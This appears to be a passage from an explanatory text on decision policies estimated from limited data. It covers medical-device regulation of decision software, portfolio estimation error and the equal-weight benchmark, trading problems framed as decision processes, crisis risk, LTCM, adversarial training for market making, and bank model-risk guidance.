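The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 relies on that independent check. It exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. A policy like the AI Clinician's would have difficulty meeting this condition. Its recommendation depends on which of 750 clusters the patient falls into and on the estimated values of all the clusters that might follow, and a doctor can't check those at the bedside. Software that doesn't meet the conditions needs authorisation from the Food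 and Drug Administration (FDA), as other devices of similar risk do. In 2024 the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates a patient's risk of having or developing sepsis. It leaves the treatment to the doctor, so its accuracy can be tested on patients treated in the usual way.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 classifies software by the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, which requires an assessment by an independent body. If those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm, as with vasopressor doses in sepsis, the software is class III, the strictest class. Manufacturers of class III devices must normally test them in clinical investigations on patients. Neither the American nor the European law sets a minimum number of records per treatment or a minimum effective sample size,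 so the manufacturer and the reviewers have to notice when a recommendation depends on a dozen patients.

Habli and colleagues argue that manufacturers should keep updating the safety case (the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe) after approval, because doctors change their behaviour once they use the system. New records then reflect both the doctors' old habits and the system's advice. If doctors follow the advice, the new records will soon include many cases of the recommended treatments, but fewer cases of the alternatives than before.

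## Trading and portfolio policies learned from market data

Price records show what a trader would have earned from most of the trades they didn't make, whereas hospital records don't show how a patient would have done on another treatment. Market data therefore avoid much of the coverage problem in the hospital studies. Estimated policies still often do badly in markets, because returns are very noisy and the most important months are rare.

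### Portfolios from estimated returns

Choosing a portfolio for the next month is an MDP with one state and one decision. In Harry Markowitz's mean-variance model of 1952, the investor wants a high expected return and a low variance, and picks the weights x that maximise

xᵀμ − (c/2) · xᵀΣx.

Here μ lists the assets' expected returns above the risk-free rate, and c measures the investor's dislike of risk. The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each asset and how much each pair moves together. The solution is x = Σ⁻¹μ/c. The plug-in version replaces μ and Σ with sample averages and covariances.

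Michaud (1989), in *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, argued that this procedure tends to maximise the effects of errors in its inputs, and that without constraints it can do worse than giving every asset the same weight. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, illustrate the problem with two assets that each have a mean return of 8 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, and whose returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If the investor mistakenly estimates the first mean at 9 percent, the weights become proportional to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91. Scaled to sum to 100 percent, they are 635 percent of the first asset and −535 percent of the second, where a negative weight means selling borrowed shares.

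An error of this size is common. With ten years of data, the estimated difference between two such means has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so it is off by at least one point about a quarter of the time. The investor expects the extreme portfolio to return 14.4 percent, but it returns 8 percent on average, with a volatility of 26 percent. This is another example of the optimizer's curse, made worse because the investor can bet almost any amount on a small difference.

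### Fourteen models against equal weights

In the best-known test, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 portfolio models with a portfolio that weights all assets equally. None of the models was consistently better than equal weighting across seven sets of monthly returns. Their main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation.

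In the 2006 draft, the researchers estimated the model each month from the previous 120 months of data and held the resulting portfolio for one month. The table shows the draft's monthly Sharpe ratios for six of the data sets (the seventh gave nearly the same results as the fifth row). The "hindsight" column shows the Sharpe ratio the mean-variance portfolio would have had if the investor had known the whole sample's means and covariances in advance.

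| Data set | Period | Assets | Equal weights | Hindsight | Plug-in | Minimum variance, no short sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 1981–2002 | 11 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| US industries | 1963–2004 | 11 | 0.14 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| Country indexes | 1970–2001 | 9 | 0.13 | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.15 |
| Market, size and value portfolios | 1963–2004 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
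| Size and value groups, plus market | 1963–2004 | 21 | 0.16 | 0.51 | −0.07 | 0.15 |
| The same groups, plus four factors | 1963–2004 | 24 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

The plug-in portfolio came close to the equal-weight portfolio only with three assets, where there was little to estimate. For the industries, its weights ranged from about −3.8 million percent to +970,000 percent. They were this extreme partly because the test scaled the risky assets' weights to add up to 100 percent, which inflates the weights enormously when large positive and negative ones nearly cancel.

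The draft also reports a version in which investors could hold the risk-free asset. Equal weighting then fell from second to ninth place by certainty-equivalent return, the risk-free return that an investor would accept in place of the strategy. No model consistently beat equal weighting in this version either, but the ranking depends on the measure more than the main result suggests.

### Why the estimate needs centuries of data

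If only the expected returns are unknown, we can calculate by hand how much data we need. With N assets and M months of data, the errors in the estimated means have covariance Σ/M, and substituting these errors into the objective gives an average loss of N/(2cM). The loss falls as 1/M, as in linear-quadratic control.

Equal weighting has a fixed loss of (S⋆² − S₌²)/(2c), where S⋆ is the best possible Sharpe ratio and S₌ is the ratio for equal weights. This assumes that the investor chooses well how much to put into risky assets overall. The plug-in portfolio is therefore better on average once

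M > N / (S⋆² − S₌²).

For the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues use monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.15 and 0.12. With 25 assets, the formula gives 3,086 months, or 257 years. The published study, which also allows for errors in the covariances, finds that around 3,000 months are needed for 25 assets and about 6,000 for 50, while analysts typically use 60 or 120.

Sampling prices more often barely improves estimates of mean returns. The average logarithmic return over ten years depends only on the first and last prices, so it is the same whether the analyst has 120 monthly prices or 2,500 daily ones.

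The 3,000-month figure depends on the Sharpe ratios of the best portfolio and the equally weighted one. When these are 0.40 and 0.20, the formula gives only 208 months. In one of the draft's simulated markets, where they were 0.1477 and 0.1447, it gave 29,227 months. But an investor in that market loses almost nothing by ignoring the data, since equal weighting already achieves 98 percent of the best Sharpe ratio.

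Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, reach similar figures by another route. When the number of assets is a fixed share η of the number of months, the plug-in portfolio's Sharpe ratio approaches the best one multiplied by

√( (1 − η) / (1 + η/S⋆²) ).

With 25 assets, 120 months of data and a best monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.144, the factor is 0.27, so the plug-in investor gets about a quarter of the available Sharpe ratio. Yuan and Zhou also explain why equal weighting is hard to beat. If one common factor drives all returns and the remaining risks average out, the equal-weight portfolio, which uses no data, approaches the optimum as the number of assets grows.

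### Shrinkage, constraints and later tests

Shrinkage is meant to improve the estimates by moving each estimated mean towards a common value. In the 2006 draft, one such method moved the means between 31 and 66 percent of the way to that value, depending on the data set. It outperformed equal weighting only in the three-asset data, and that difference could easily have been chance.

Ignoring the estimated means altogether worked better. The portfolio in the last column of the table, which minimises variance and bans short sales, beat equal weights in four of the six data sets, though the difference was statistically significant in only one. The ban helps because it has the same effect as shrinking the covariances of the assets whose weights it holds at zero. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) explains this equivalence, citing a 2003 proof by Jagannathan and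 Ma.

Robust optimisation, which plans for the worst plausible model, leads to different portfolios depending on what the investor doubts. If the doubt concerns only the expected returns, extreme caution gives the minimum-variance portfolio. If it concerns the whole distribution of returns, extreme caution gives equal weights, which do not depend on the data at all, according to a 2012 proof cited in the same paper.

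*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) blames short samples rather than optimisation, and reports that optimised portfolios usually beat equal weights when the expected returns come from longer histories, or even from invented but plausible assumptions. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) finds that investors with modest forecasting ability gain substantially from the mean-variance approach. Both papers are compatible with the original finding, because they replace the poor estimates with better information. An investor still has to judge whether the forecasts are good, and ten years of returns are weak evidence for that too.

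The type of asset may also matter. Platanakis, Sutcliffe and Ye (2020), in *Horses for Courses*, found that mean-variance optimization was better for dividing money among asset classes, while equal weights were better for choosing individual stocks.

*The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the 2009 study with data up to 2023. No strategy beat equal weights on every data set and measure, but more strategies than in the earlier study beat them on some. The plug-in portfolio had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights on the 24-asset data (0.42 against 0.19) and a lower one on the industry data (0.06 against 0.22). Both differences were statistically significant. An investor couldn't have known in advance which portfolio would do better on a given data set.

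### Execution, market making and hedging

Many trading problems involve a sequence of decisions. The usual ways of writing three of them as MDPs are as follows.

| Problem | State | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution: selling a large holding by a deadline | Time left, shares left, current orders in the market | How much to sell now, or at what price to offer it | Price received, compared with the price at the start |
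| Market making: offering to buy and sell all day | Shares held, volatility, recent orders | The buying and selling prices to quote | Trading profit plus the change in value of the shares held |
| Hedging: offsetting the risk of an option already sold | Share price, time to expiry, current hedge | How many shares to hold | Minus the trading costs and the remaining loss |

Price data are unusually informative about how to execute trades. A trader who must sell ten small lots within ten periods can spread them over the periods in 92,378 ways, and one recorded day of prices shows what each way would have earned, whereas a hospital stay shows the result of only one sequence of treatments. But all these results come from the same day, so they count as one observation of how prices move.

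A trading policy computed from a model without price impact works only while the trader is too small to move the price. Suppose the trader has 100,000 shares to sell, and the price is expected to fall by 1 cent per period. Under such a model, the best policy is to sell everything at once, at a predicted cost of zero. But if every 10,000 shares sold in a period lower the price of all that period's sales by 1 cent, selling everything at once costs $10,000. The best plan then spreads the sales over six periods, with the largest first, and costs about $3,700. The trader can't measure this effect from records of other people's small trades, and has to either make large trades or assume a formula.

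Market makers also lack data on who would have traded at prices that nobody quoted. This gap is easier to fill than similar gaps in medical data, because a firm can try unusual quotes with small sums and usually sees the result within the day.

### A few crisis months

In a crisis, prices fall together, buyers disappear, and lenders ask for their money back. Crisis months are rare, but a single one can cost more than years of normal trading earn. They also come in clusters, so six of them may amount to only two independent events.

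Suppose a trader can hold cash, which earns nothing, or a position that gains 0.3 percent in a calm month and loses 12 percent in a crisis month. Once a crisis starts, the trader can't sell the position until it ends, because nobody will buy. The trader has 20 years of records, with 234 calm months and two three-month crises. The records cover both actions, because a small trader doesn't affect when crises happen. The plug-in policy picks the action with the higher average return in these records.

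| Records used | Crisis months | Average monthly return from holding | Plug-in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 240 months | 6 | −0.008% | cash |
| One crisis month removed | 5 | +0.043% | hold |
| One whole crisis removed | 3 | +0.144% | hold |

Removing 1 month out of 240 reverses the policy, but this proves little by itself, since one observation can reverse any close decision. The uncertainty of the estimate matters more. If crises really start about twice in 20 years and last three months on average, the number of crisis months in such a record has a standard deviation of about 5.5. The average return from holding then has a standard error of about 0.28 percentage points, dozens of times larger than the estimate of −0.008, so whether the position makes or loses money can't be determined from these records.

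Under the same assumptions, about 13 percent of 20-year records contain no crisis. A trader with one of those records would see a gain of 0.3 percent every month. Daily data would turn the 240 months into about 5,000 observations but would still contain only two crises.

Pessimism leads to a clear choice here because cash is an alternative with a known value. Doctors have no such alternative, since withholding treatment is also risky, and neither does a bank that has already sold an option.

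### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management was an American hedge fund that bet on price differences between similar securities, mostly expecting them to narrow. It entered 1998 with about $4.7 billion of its own capital and more than $25 of assets for every dollar of capital. In August, Russia defaulted on its domestic debt. Investors everywhere rushed into the safest securities, and the differences the fund had bet on widened together. The fund lost about $1.8 billion that month. In September, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue in which 14 banks put in $3.6 billion to prevent a collapse.

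LTCM relied on risk estimates from past prices, though it didn't solve an empirical MDP. Using its models, LTCM estimated the standard deviation of its daily result at about $45 million, or about $206 million a month if the days are independent. The August loss was almost nine times the monthly figure. The finance scholar Philippe Jorion argued in 2000 that the fund had relied too heavily on recent history. He also criticised its use of the same covariance matrix to choose positions and to measure their risk, since the chosen positions are likely to be those whose risk the matrix understates.

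Estimation error therefore explains much of why the fund thought such large positions were safe, but less of the loss itself. Even if true daily volatility had been $100 million, more than double the estimate, the August loss would have been about four standard deviations. Borrowing turned small price changes into large losses of capital. Other firms were selling the same positions, and LTCM was too large to sell without pushing prices further against itself. Nobody can divide the loss exactly among these causes. More years of passive price data would have improved the volatility estimate but wouldn't have shown what happens when a fund of that size has to sell.

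### Training against an adversary

If the records contain too few crises, a firm can train its policy in a simulator that produces difficult conditions on purpose. Much of this work on market making starts from the Avellaneda–Stoikov model, in which the market maker centres its quotes on

price − q · c · σ² · (time left),

where q is the number of shares held, c is risk aversion and σ is volatility. A market maker with too many shares lowers its quotes to attract buyers. If it estimates σ from calm data and the true value is twice as high, it makes only a quarter of the adjustment it should.

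*Robust Market Making* (2025) credits Spooner and Savani with the first use of adversarial training for market making. They turned the model into a game in which an adversary controls the market conditions and gains whatever the market maker loses. An adversary that can move the price by up to d per step in either direction will always move it the full d against the shares held, so holding q shares costs d·|q| per step. The market maker therefore learns to hold few shares, without an explicit penalty for holding them. The 2025 paper also lets the market maker decline to quote, which helps when conditions are bad.

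*Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) makes the simulated market more realistic by letting trades move the price and having each order temporarily make others more likely, so that orders arrive in clusters. If each order triggers 0.8 further orders on average, the average cluster contains five orders. At 0.95 it contains 20, so a modest error in estimating this number from calm data can lead to badly underestimating a rush of selling.

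The paper calls one method more robust than another if its average result in the worst 10 percent of runs is better and there is no sign that the gain comes from ending the day with a larger bet on the price direction. This is a sensible test, but it may reveal little about how methods perform in crises. If a crisis occurs in 1 percent of runs, at least 90 percent of the runs in that average are bad days without a crisis.

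When a bank hedges an option, this protection can increase its loss if the share price rises. Suppose a bank has sold an option that pays the buyer the amount by which a share, now at 100, ends below 95. In the bank's calm data, the share ends at either 110 or 90. Selling 0.25 borrowed shares then gives a loss of 2.5 in both cases, before counting the price of the option. If the share falls to 70 instead, the bank loses 17.5. A bank that plans for 110, 90 and 70 sells 0.625 shares, which limits its loss at those prices to 6.25. However, it loses 6.25 instead of 2.5 if the share rises to 110. If the share falls to 50, which neither plan considered, the second bank still loses 13.75.

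Training against an adversary protects a policy only against the conditions the designer allowed. For example, a policy trained in a simulator where competitors are never forced to sell won't learn to survive forced selling. Evidence from real markets is also limited. *Robustness in Sequential Decision Making under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026), which studies high-frequency market making, notes that comparatively little research has examined whether the benefits of robustness persist when market conditions change.

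### What bank supervisors expect

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank supervisors replaced their guidance on such models with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which lists data constraints among the sources of a model's risk. It describes testing on data from outside the sample and from other periods, comparing predictions with outcomes, and monitoring a model as markets change. Under the guidance, banks should also consider the combined risk of models that share assumptions or data. Models built on data from the same calm years can fail together in a crisis.

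The guidance sets no minimum number of crisis observations, and comparing predictions with outcomes is a weak check on rare events. In the two-regime example, a five-year monitoring period would have about a 60 percent chance of containing no new crisis, and in that case the model would appear to work well throughout.

The guidance is not binding. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It applies to the large banks that lend to hedge funds like LTCM, but not to the funds themselves.

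The text excludes generative and "agentic" AI as too new and fast-changing, but covers other AI models. It doesn't define "agentic", so it is unclear how a bank should classify a learned policy that places its own trades. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.
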